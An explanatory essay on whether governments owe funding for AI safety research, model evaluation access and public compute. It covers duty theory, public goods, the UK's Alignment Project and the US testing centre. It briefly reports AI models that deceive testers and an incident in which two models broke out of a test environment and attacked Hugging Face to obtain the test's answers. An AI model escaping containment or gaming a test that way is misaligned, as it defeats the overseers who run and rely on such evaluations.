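# Whether governments have duties to fund AI safety research, evaluation access or public compute

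## What it would mean for a government to owe support to AI safety work

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from accident, misuse or loss of human control. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Companies that build AI do some of this work, and governments have begun to support it by paying researchers, securing access for outsiders who want to test a company's models, and providing computing power to people who could not afford it.

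Whether a government owes support to AI safety work is a different question from whether the support is a good idea. A science minister with one budget might receive three requests. A university group wants money to study how AI models deceive their testers. A testing body wants the minister to make a company open its newest model to inspection. Some smaller universities want time on a national supercomputer. If the minister refuses all three, the refusal may breach a duty. It may instead be a mistake the minister was entitled to make, or the right decision because the money did more good in hospitals. The answer can differ for each request.

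### Money, access and computing power

Research funding means grants, salaries and fellowships for work that companies would not pay for, or would not publish. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as an example of research that supports long-term growth but offers little short-term return to any one company.

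Evaluation access is the permission and technical means to test a model. It ranges from sending ordinary queries, as any customer can, to inspecting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government can test models itself, as the UK AI Security Institute and a centre in the US Commerce Department do, or it can secure access for independent evaluators, who neither developed the model nor answer to the company that did. Testers must be paid, but the access itself requires the company's consent or a legal power to override its refusal, so a duty to provide it would be largely a duty to use government authority.

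Public compute is computing power that a public body provides or pays for and researchers share. It is mostly time on specialised chips, along with the storage, software and technicians needed to use them.

A safety researcher outside a large company can lack funding, access to models and computing power all at once. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) describes funding and technical infrastructure as barriers that may compound. It reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia, and that the computing used to train such models doubles roughly every five months. Companies therefore hold the models most worth testing and decide who may inspect them. Researchers at poorer universities often rely on the free versions of commercial systems, which, as *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the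 Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, a company can restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time. A grant alone does not give researchers permission to inspect a model, and it is usually too small to pay for the hardware to build a comparable one.

US federal spending on AI research is small compared with private investment in AI. CSIS puts non-defence federal spending at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, a year for which a national commission had urged $16 billion, rising to $32 billion in 2026. The newest official tables are in the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Excluding the military's share, they show the same $3.3 billion for 2025 and about $2.2 billion in the president's request for 2026, which Congress need not follow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report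 2026* (2026) counts $285.9 billion of US private AI investment in 2025, more than eighty times the federal figure. The comparison is loose because private investment pays for much besides research, and safety is only a part of what the federal money covers.

### Kinds of duty

"The government owes this" can mean several things, and an argument that establishes one of them may leave the others untouched.

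A legal duty comes from a statute, a constitution or a treaty, while a moral duty rests on moral reasons and applies whether or not it is written into law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) makes the same distinction between legal and moral rights. Governments also take on political duties through their public commitments and the terms on which they hold office, and they answer to legislatures and voters for meeting them. A government that pledges at a summit to fund a testing body and then fails to do so has broken a political duty, even if no court would hear the case.

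Negative duties require a government to refrain from harm. For example, it must not run its benefits system on software that it knows to be dangerous. Positive duties require it to do something, so a duty to give any of the three kinds of support would be positive. Sceptics of positive duties have long objected that they cost money and that their total cost can exceed what anyone has. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Holmes and Sunstein, is that enforcing negative rights costs money too, since a right against assault needs police and courts. This reply seems correct but limited.

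The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a harder difficulty, which is that some rights don't settle who must fulfil them. Without institutions, everyone still has a duty not to assault others, but a right to health care doesn't oblige anyone in particular to become a doctor. The problem is acute for safety research. A discovery in Toronto could protect people in Lagos, so the duty to fund it could fall on Canada, on Nigeria, on the United States because so many of the companies are there, or on every state in part. Until a statute or treaty assigns the duty, a person can firmly believe that somebody ought to pay without being able to say who.

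Duties also differ in how much they fix in advance. A perfect duty leaves little discretion, as when a government must pay a pension of a set amount on a set date. An imperfect duty lets its holder choose how, when and how much to do. Kant's standard case is beneficence, the duty to help others, which has no specific upper or lower limit. A duty to support safety research would almost certainly be imperfect unless a law set an amount, because the idea of safety doesn't imply any particular sum.

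Philosophers disagree about how much freedom an imperfect duty leaves. Galvin's *Kant on Imperfect Duties* describes a rigorist reading, on which nobody may pass up an available act of beneficence merely to pursue a nonmoral interest, and defends a looser "latitudinal" reading, on which one sometimes may. Applied to budgets, the rigorist reading would forbid a government to drop a useful safety grant in favour of a prestige project, while the latitudinal reading would allow it, provided that the government did not abandon the aim altogether. On either reading, the government could fund hospitals instead. An imperfect duty is therefore easy to assert, but breaches are hard to identify. Ten years of spending nothing would look like a breach, but a small and badly chosen programme probably would not.

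### Who could complain

Some duties are owed to a particular person. In the standard definition, one party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty *to that party* to do it. An employee, for example, has such a claim to wages. Gilbert's *Rights and Demands* (2025) treats a duty to someone as the same thing as that person's standing to demand the action. A government may also owe something to the public at large, but then it is much less clear who may demand it.

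An American case shows how much this matters. In 2019 Hilman Jordan shot and killed a neighbour, Jawaid Bhutto, in Washington. Jordan was on conditional release from a psychiatric hospital, under a court order with nineteen conditions that bound both Jordan and the city's behavioural health department. The department broke five of them. When Jordan tested positive for marijuana four times, it neither told the court nor returned Jordan to hospital, though the order required both. Bhutto's widow, Nafisa Hoodbhoy, sued the city, but the D.C. Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of her suit in *Hoodbhoy v. District of Columbia* (2022).

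The judges applied the "public duty doctrine" without finding that the department had behaved acceptably. Under this doctrine, the city owes protective services to the public as a whole, not to any individual. To get round it, a claimant must show a special relationship, which requires either both direct contact with the agency and justified reliance on it, or a statute that explicitly protects a particular class of people. Hoodbhoy argued that Jordan's neighbours faced a greater danger than other residents. The judges replied that few public dangers fall evenly on everyone, and that being at higher risk had never been enough to establish a special relationship.

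Someone harmed by an AI system that the state failed to test would have an even weaker case, because there would be no court order to cite and no known dangerous person whom an agency had undertaken to supervise. A researcher without a grant would not get far either, except perhaps by arguing that the selection was unfair. But the ruling governs only negligence suits in one jurisdiction. The doctrine also has critics on that court, including a judge who had earlier called it "analytically bankrupt", though the city's council wrote it into law in 2016 before the full court could reconsider it. The ruling covers only failures to protect. Where the city directly injures someone, ordinary negligence law applies (though sovereign immunity may still block the suit), so the distinction between positive and negative duties has legal consequences. A duty to the public at large is still a duty, but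 it is up to legislatures, auditors and voters to enforce it.

### Why a worthwhile programme is not yet a duty

Suppose a city has $10 million left to spend and is considering three projects that would each cost that much. A flood wall would prevent $30 million of damage, a clinic would bring benefits worth $25 million, and a laboratory for testing AI systems would bring benefits worth $20 million. All three are worthwhile, but the city can afford only one. If it had a duty to fund every worthwhile project, it would break at least two duties whatever it did. Higher taxes would let it fund more projects, but there would always be more worthwhile projects than money to fund them.

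If the city promised a pension to a retired firefighter who is quite well off, it owes the firefighter the pension even though the money would do more good at the clinic.

A consequentialist, who holds that a government must do whatever has the best results, might answer that the city does owe the flood wall, and perhaps that the pension matters only because broken promises have bad effects. Even on that view, the laboratory's $20 million of benefits does not establish a duty to fund it, because another use of the money might do more good, even if the laboratory's benefits exceed its costs. For everyone else, a good project becomes an obligation only when there is a further reason: a promise, a statute, someone's right, responsibility for having caused the danger, or a role that only the state can fill.

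### Public goods and free-riding

The most common basis offered for such a duty is the claim that safety research is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the economists' definition of a public good as one that a person can use without leaving less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone from using. National defence is the textbook case. The definition does not depend on who pays for the good.

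A proposed method for detecting hidden sabotage in code that a model has written might cost $100 million to develop and, once published, save each of five AI companies $40 million in accidents and lawsuits. Together the companies would gain $200 million, twice the cost, but none would gain enough to justify paying for it alone.

| Who pays (equal shares) | Net gain of each payer, $ million | Net gain of each non-payer, $ million |
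|---|---|---|
| One company | −60 | 40 |
| Four companies | 15 | 40 |
| All five | 20 | – |
| Nobody | – | 0 |

All five companies do better if everyone pays than if nobody does. But a company that expects the other four to pay gains $40 million by not paying and only $20 million by paying. Enjoying a good that others pay for without contributing to it is called free-riding. If each company waits for the others, nobody develops the method and the five together miss out on $100 million of net benefit. The same reasoning applies if the five are states.

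Free riding is not always in a company's interest. If the project would collapse without the fifth company, that company should pay, because $20 million is better than nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* limits the problem to cases where one member's decision has little effect on what the others contribute. It quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Frontier developers are few enough to resemble the two neighbours, so perhaps they could fund the work through a consortium, without public money.

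A consortium would still count only its members' gains. Suppose the research costs $300 million and is worth $200 million to the companies and $500 million to everybody else. The companies will decline to fund it, and society will miss a net gain of $400 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The shortfall may vary between companies, though. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In the model, competition generally pushed the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier could invest too little because it did not capture the full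 value of its safety work. This theoretical result concerns product safety, and basic research is probably more prone to underinvestment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is undersupplied because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others.

The label "public good" fits some of the three kinds of support better than others. Research findings qualify if they are published, but not if a company keeps them to itself, since it can then exclude everyone else. Test results are also a public good if the tester releases them, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues on this basis for publicly funded evaluation institutes that are legally insulated from developers. Computing power is not a public good in the economists' sense, because two groups cannot use the same hour on a chip and an administrator can refuse anyone an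 account. The case for public compute therefore has to rest on what researchers produce with it, or on fairness.

Even for published research, the step from "public good" to "the government must pay" needs more premises. Adam Smith accepted this step, listing among the sovereign's duties the upkeep of public works that benefit a great society but would never repay an individual. There are also old objections to it. People free-ride less than the theory predicts. In laboratory games, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions to a common pot typically reach 40% to 60% of the ideal level, though they fall as the game repeats. Governments cannot easily find out what a public good is worth, because people who expect to be charged for it have reason to understate its value to them. Some taxpayers will lose overall, and libertarians deny that a benefit to others justifies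 forcing anyone to pay. Governments may also free-ride on each other, each excusing its own inaction with the same reasoning that shows the market will do too little.

A more important gap for AI is that a state can fix free-riding without spending its own money, by making the beneficiaries pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance, run through a pool that the AI firms or their insurers own, would amount to a forced joint venture in safety research. It still calls public grants essential for correcting the undersupply of exploratory research, and acknowledges that insurers would not fund speculative techniques unrelated to their clients' existing products.

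### The arguments for a duty, and a rival

The public goods argument holds that the state must pay for safety research because everyone gains from it, no private party can recover its full value, and only the state can tax all who benefit. A second argument is that a government needs to understand AI systems in order to regulate them, buy them or defend against them. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) adds that federal research can bring neutrality, continuity and access to classified material to evaluation. The argument from unequal access appeals to fairness and scientific independence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes a modest version of it, asking for enough computing capacity to test companies' claims without depending on those companies, rather than a general entitlement to unlimited computing. Lawyers who argue from the protection of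 life hold that states are already obliged to guard people against grave dangers, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this obligation to AI even without scientific consensus about the threat. The opposing argument is that developers should pay because they create the risk and profit from it, in which case the state's duty might be to charge them for the work.

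## Paying for research: the UK's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a fund, led by the British government, that pays researchers in several countries to work on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the fund and also tests frontier models. The project is a practical test of the public goods argument, because taxpayers cover part of the cost and anyone can use the published research.

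The institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. The official listing, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, sets out two questions for applicants: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Universities, non-profits and companies could apply. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, and those shortlisted had four weeks to improve their proposals with a sponsor's help. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients could also get computing time, advice from the institute's own alignment researchers and, for commercial ideas, private investment.

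The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The institute funded 60, about one application in thirteen. The winners are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 a project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also backed the fund, as did several charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The government's announcement gives OpenAI's share but does not break down the rest, so the cost to British taxpayers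 could be well below £27 million.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue hidden aims. The system also tracks where web information came from and how far to trust it.

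The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying alignment as a problem of incentives and information. They model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and how that changes when designers make the system remember some things and forget others. Controlling a system's memory may give designers a means of control that employers lack, because nobody can make a human employee forget on command.

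Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible models today's optimisers will produce. The behaviour of Silverstein and Ganguli's method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards better-behaved models.

The institute has described what these teams hope to do, but neither its February announcement nor the fund's page reports any findings. The fund is too new to be faulted for this, but it does not yet provide evidence that public money makes AI safer.

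### The second round and the institute's budget

When ministers announced the grants at an international AI summit in India, they said that a second round would open that summer. By August 2026, the AI Security Institute had written on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It gave no reason for the change, but said it expected to run other academic grant schemes.

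It is hard to call this a breach of duty. The February announcement was more a plan than a promise, and no researcher had a claim to a grant from a round that never opened. A team that spent the spring preparing an application has some reason to complain, but earlier notice would have resolved that complaint. If the duty to fund safety research is imperfect, the government may also switch schemes, so whether it kept up its overall support matters more.

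DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. A flat £60 million buys less each year as prices rise. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for the same period.

Security incidents involving AI then changed the government's view of the risk. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in incidents during testing, and that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Two days later the chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes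 an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half of its planned budget for the four years to 2030. The Treasury did not state a period, but if it spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget would rise from £60 million a year to £100 million. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants to outside researchers.

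So the government shelved the second round and sharply raised its support for the institute in the same year. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), Healey, the chancellor, called national security the first duty of any government. But that duty leaves the government to choose how to protect the country, and it supports the rest of the package, such as £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for cyber defence, at least as well as it supports alignment grants.

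### From a public good to a public duty

The argument that the British government owes something like the Alignment Project, and is not merely wise to run it, has six steps.

1. Published alignment methods are a public good.
2. Companies therefore fund too little alignment research.
3. Charitable donors will not reliably fund the rest.
4. Without the missing research, people face a real chance of serious harm.
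5. Public money can produce the research at a reasonable cost.
6. A government must supply what its people seriously need and cannot get by other means.

Only the last claim turns a worthwhile fund into an obligation, and someone can reject it while accepting the other five.

The factual claims also have weak points. The Alignment Project accepts for-profit firms and offers them private investment to develop commercial products. The argument does not apply to a grant to a firm that keeps its results private.

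Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* makes the fullest case that safety research is underfunded. The US advocacy group was responding to OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that two of its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. The group says companies have not solved such problems because competition pushes them to put more capable models first and because the research is exceptionally difficult. Only the first reason explains why companies would spend too little. A hard problem justifies more public money only if money helps to solve it, and the group itself says that interpretability methods still explain only portions of a model's behaviour and that researchers have not found defences that reliably withstand attack.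 It cites the Human Genome Project as a case in which federal money paid for a breakthrough, but the people who planned that project knew what a finished genome would look like, whereas nobody has a comparable description of a solved alignment problem.

The argument also doesn't settle how much a government should spend. The technology news site DIGIT called £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development, which shows where companies' priorities lie but not how much safety research is worth buying. The institute's shortlist of 101 second-stage proposals is a better guide. The institute turned down 41 of them, which would have cost about £18 million more at the average grant size. If the reviewers thought most of those 41 were good, a government that accepted all six steps would need a reason not to fund them.

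### Why British taxpayers should pay for everyone's safety

Other countries can use the project's published findings. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, applies the public goods argument to countries. It compares AI safety to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, which benefit people everywhere regardless of who paid for them. Each government is therefore tempted to free-ride on the others' spending, and it has a further reason to hold back if it fears that its rivals will spend on offensive AI instead.

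Self-interest can overcome this when an actor gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. The paper calls such actors a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose Britain receives 3% of the world's benefit from safety research, roughly its share of world output. A £27 million programme pays for itself within Britain once its benefit to the world reaches £900 million. Above that, Britain is better off with the programme, even though other countries get the remaining 97% of the benefit free.

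Suppose the worldwide benefit is £500 million. Britain would receive £15 million of that, which is less than the cost, so a purely self-interested British government would decline to pay and the world would lose £473 million of net benefit. In this case, Britain can owe the money only if it has duties to people abroad, or if it belongs to a group of countries that each owe a share.

A country's fair share depends on the rule for dividing the cost. In the example below, three invented countries split a £100 million programme. Country A is rich and has most of the frontier developers, B is rich and has a few, and C is poor and has none. They have 50%, 10% and 40% of the combined population, and 80%, 16% and 4% of the combined income.

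| Rule for dividing the cost | A pays, £ million | B pays, £ million | C pays, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount per person | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| In proportion to national income | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| In proportion to frontier AI development | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Britain resembles country B, whose bill varies little between the rules. C's bill varies by up to £40 million. C would pay ten times as much if charged per person as it would if charged by income, for protection against systems it did not build. The UN climate convention addressed a similar dispute with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share the task but do not all owe the same. Blomquist and colleagues point out that poorer countries also worry that safety requirements will slow their access to the technology. A promise that safe AI will make everyone rich later does not answer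 this worry, because those countries could lose both the near-term benefits and any say in the rules.

Fair shares also depend on how a public good is produced. Some public goods depend on the single best effort. A breakthrough in alignment is probably one of them, because once one team finds a reliable method, nobody gains from a second team finding it. That favours concentrating money in the few countries with strong research groups, with others helping to pay. Other public goods depend on the weakest effort. If an unsafe system built anywhere can do harm everywhere, rich countries have reason to pay for monitoring in poor ones. The Alignment Project fits the best-effort pattern, since it drew applicants from 42 countries and funded work in eight.

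No formula sets how much each country contributes. Canada and Australia joined Britain, but no US or Chinese government body is listed as a backer, even though most of the leading developers are in those two countries. British money is not wasted when another country fails to contribute, because the fund consists of 60 separate projects, each of which can succeed without the others. If the danger is grave enough, the failure of other countries to pay would be a poor reason for Britain to withhold further funding, even if it has already contributed its share.

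Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that talk of a shared global duty can reduce the pressure on the few states and companies with the most power to make AI safe. They suggest building outwards from national and regional programmes, as nuclear and aviation safety did, so that it stays clear who is responsible for what.

### Whether public money replaces private money

AI companies and charities already pay for outside safety research, so a public fund might partly replace their money. Economists call this crowding out. If the government spends £10 million and private funders cut their own grants by £4 million in response, total research funding rises by only £6 million, and each extra pound costs taxpayers £1.67.

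There is private money that public funding could displace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Thinking Machines Lab (2026), in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. Charitable funding is far larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution, a very new alignment non-profit, raised $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That is about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

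Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, raised the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. The comparison is imperfect because a patent lets a company profit from a drug that builds on public research, so public discoveries attract private money. A method for keeping AI systems honest may offer no such profit, in which case there will be less private money to attract or drive away. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending in Britain brings in £2 of private research spending on average, but that average covers every field of research.

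The Alignment Project's record is mildly encouraging, because private backers added money after the public launch, whereas crowding out would have led them to hold back. But OpenAI might have given its £5.6 million to other researchers anyway, so the fund's growth does not prove that total spending rose. Funders can also try to limit crowding out by choosing projects carefully. In *Grants*, the AI Security Institute asks applicants to another scheme, the Challenge Fund, for research that would not otherwise take place. Applicants have a strong incentive to say this about their own projects, so reviewers have to judge for themselves.

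Private funding for safety research can depend on AI share prices in a way that public funding does not. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. A crash in AI shares could cut safety research just when companies were under the most pressure to economise. If the listings succeed, donors could outspend the British government many times over. The claim that charities will not fill the gap would then look much weaker, and the government might do better to pay for what donors cannot provide, such as legal access to models.

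Companies may also be glad to let taxpayers pay. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, welcomes the extra £120 million for the institute, which techUK had requested in its submission to the Treasury. The institute's work can benefit both the industry and the public, but it is fair to ask why the industry did not offer to pay for more of it.

### Company money in a public fund

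Some of the companies whose models need fixing help to pay for the Alignment Project, and they could steer it towards questions that suit them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that the institute could fund. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and the institute planned to decide by November, while OpenAI announced its grant the following February.

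Anthropic and Amazon, however, backed the fund from the beginning. Backers can influence a fund without picking its projects, by affecting which questions it covers and by declining to pay again if they dislike the answers. Both of the fund's questions are technical, and neither covers whether companies should slow down or how far to trust their statements about safety. Nothing suggests that company money is the reason, since a government institute might well have chosen the same questions alone.

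The AI Security Institute also lists a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind among the advisers who guide the fund's direction. Buck Shlegeris, who sits on the same board, comes from outside the companies. He runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that Stan reports investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach.

A more direct conflict of interest involves Bengio, who sits on the advisory board and founded LawZero, which received one of the grants. Reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in the choice, but the institute's announcement does not explain how it handled the overlap.

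Refusing company money would protect the fund's independence, but without OpenAI's contribution the institute would have had to drop about a dozen average-sized projects or ask taxpayers to pay for them. A compulsory fee on developers would avoid this choice, because a company could not withhold it. Public research depends more heavily on companies in the October package, under which OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models to a biosecurity laboratory that receives £100 million of public money. Scientists there may find it harder to criticise the two companies.

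### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety research makes AI systems more powerful, so a government that funds it may speed up the technology it is worried about. In the Stanford project, for example, Silverstein and Ganguli's team will test whether a change to part of the transformer, the standard design for language models, makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, every developer will have a better way to train models, whether or not they use it to improve safety.

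Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work can be cleanly separated from capability, such as output monitoring tools, test procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They consider other work closely tied to capability, including technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing very capable systems. Much of what the Alignment Project funds therefore falls into the second group.

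A project of this kind can do net harm even if it works. Suppose a method cuts each deployed system's chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, but also makes the systems so useful that companies deploy 300 of them instead of 100. The expected number of accidents rises from two to three. If companies had deployed only 150, the expected number would have fallen to 1.5. A funder would need to estimate the effects on both risk per system and deployment, and nobody can do that with much confidence before the research is done.

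Supporters of such research can answer that developers have strong commercial reasons to look for performance gains and would find most of them anyway, so public money would mainly add safety. But this reply strengthens the objection about crowding out, because research that improves performance is what companies are most likely to fund themselves. Both objections are reasons to spend public money on work with little commercial value, such as monitoring and incident response. Funders can also look for capabilities that help defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that some cyber skills, such as detecting an intrusion, fit this description, and it is offering grants to test whether developers can train for those skills selectively.

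Secrecy is another possible remedy, and Blomquist and colleagues mention trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure. However, a government that let only approved users read the findings could not justify public funding with the public goods argument. It would need another reason, such as national security.

### Nozick's objection

Taxpayers could object that they did not ask for the research, even if it works, does no harm and replaces no private money. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness, which holds that people who benefit from a joint scheme owe it their share of the effort. He imagined a neighbourhood where residents set up a public address system and each take a day to play records, read the news and tell stories. One resident has sometimes opened a window to listen, but never agreed to take part. Nozick thought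 this resident had no duty to give up a day to run the broadcast, because people may not hand out benefits and then demand something in return.

On this view, the government treats taxpayers the way the broadcasters treat the neighbour, by providing safety research that some of them never wanted and taxing them to pay for it. The institute's planned £60 million a year comes to less than £1 per UK resident, but the objection does not depend on the amount.

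George Klosko, in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), defended the principle by restricting it. He argued that people can owe a share towards goods they did not choose if the goods are indispensable to a decent life and worth more to each person than they cost, and if the burden is divided fairly. Defence qualifies, but a neighbourhood broadcast does not. This seems right about the broadcast, which a person could do without. Since nobody can opt out of being safer, a taxpayer's failure to sign up is little evidence of what he or she wants.

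It is less clear that alignment research passes Klosko's test. Safety from disastrous AI failures may well be indispensable, but a grant buys only a chance of it, possibly a very small one. Governments do tax people for uncertain protection, such as vaccine stockpiles for a pandemic that may never come. The case for paying then depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, so people who doubt the danger will also doubt that they owe anything.

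Nozick's minimal state exists to protect people against force, theft and fraud, so it might allow some of this spending. If police may pursue someone who hacks a hospital, perhaps the state may also pay for research on how to stop an AI system from doing the same. A follower of Nozick would still want the developers to pay before other taxpayers did. The objection also applies to most public science, including research on cancer and climate, so it gives no special reason to cut alignment grants. A consistent libertarian would want those other grants cut too.

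### Grants from the US National Science Foundation

The Alignment Project sets money aside specifically for alignment research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computing research, has mostly funded safety work within a much broader AI programme, where it competes with other aims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how much the NSF's computing directorate spent on "trustworthy AI" between 2018 and 2022. For each year, analysts searched the agency's database for AI grants, drew 100 at random from about 1,000 results, and used their titles and abstracts to sort them by purpose.

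They found that research mainly about trustworthy AI received 10% to 15% of AI funding, with no clear trend over the five years, although official strategies increasingly emphasised it. Robustness, which includes safety, received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy research's share grew from under 1% to over 6%. Programmes devoted to trustworthy AI received about $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for all the agency's AI research.

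The analysts warned that these were rough estimates based on their own judgement. In a sample of at most 100 grants a year, a share of 2% may reflect only one or two awards. The category is also broader than AI safety research, since it includes fairness and privacy, so the share for preventing serious harm was probably well below 10%. The figures describe NSF funding before the present generation of models.

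The same study mentions that federal grants paid for much of the early academic work behind modern machine learning. This gives a different basis for a duty. If public money helped create the technology, the government bears some responsibility for its dangers, whether or not safety is a public good. But that responsibility is weaker because the grants came long before anyone could foresee today's systems, and companies have made most of the decisions since.

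Recent American funding has been less predictable. The NSF has tried to cancel grants that it had already awarded. FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* reports that in August 2026 the agency invited applications for $1.5 billion of new research in fields from physics to biology, but the money depends on Congress's annual appropriations. In December 2025 US Senators Hassan and Banks introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, which would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to hold prize competitions in interpretability and in defending AI products against attack. Prizes pay only the winners, after the work is done, so a researcher with no other funding could not afford to enter. Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged Congress to pass the bill and also to appropriate money for research programmes, because a law that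 creates a programme does not fund it.

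## Testing by voluntary agreement: the US government's AI testing centre

The US government tests frontier models through a small centre in the Commerce Department. American companies build most of these models, so the centre has a better chance than any other public body of learning what the models can do before customers get them. But it has no legal power over the companies and can test only what they agree to hand over.

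The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), FedScoop reported. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Congress has never established the centre in law, so each administration can easily rename or reorganise it.

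### What developers hand over

A developer that signs an agreement with the centre lets government staff test its models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

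Developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. They train the ordinary version to refuse dangerous requests, so if it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers can't tell whether it could do so without the safeguards. Testers need to know this because users keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone who stole a copy of the model could remove the safeguards.

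Some tests take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join in. To check whether a model gives accurate help with a nuclear weapon, testers need to know the right answers, which are secret. Companies and most independent evaluators could not write such a test alone. This is probably the best reason for a government to do some of the testing itself instead of paying others.

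Testing methods are still immature, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who says there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking would miss a serious mistake made along the way.

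### What the centre cannot require

No law obliges a developer to take part, to delay a release until the tests are finished or to fix what the testers find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, adds that nobody else in the federal government has to listen to the centre. It also reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute but none found by the American centre. The centre may have found some that the companies left out, but outsiders cannot tell.

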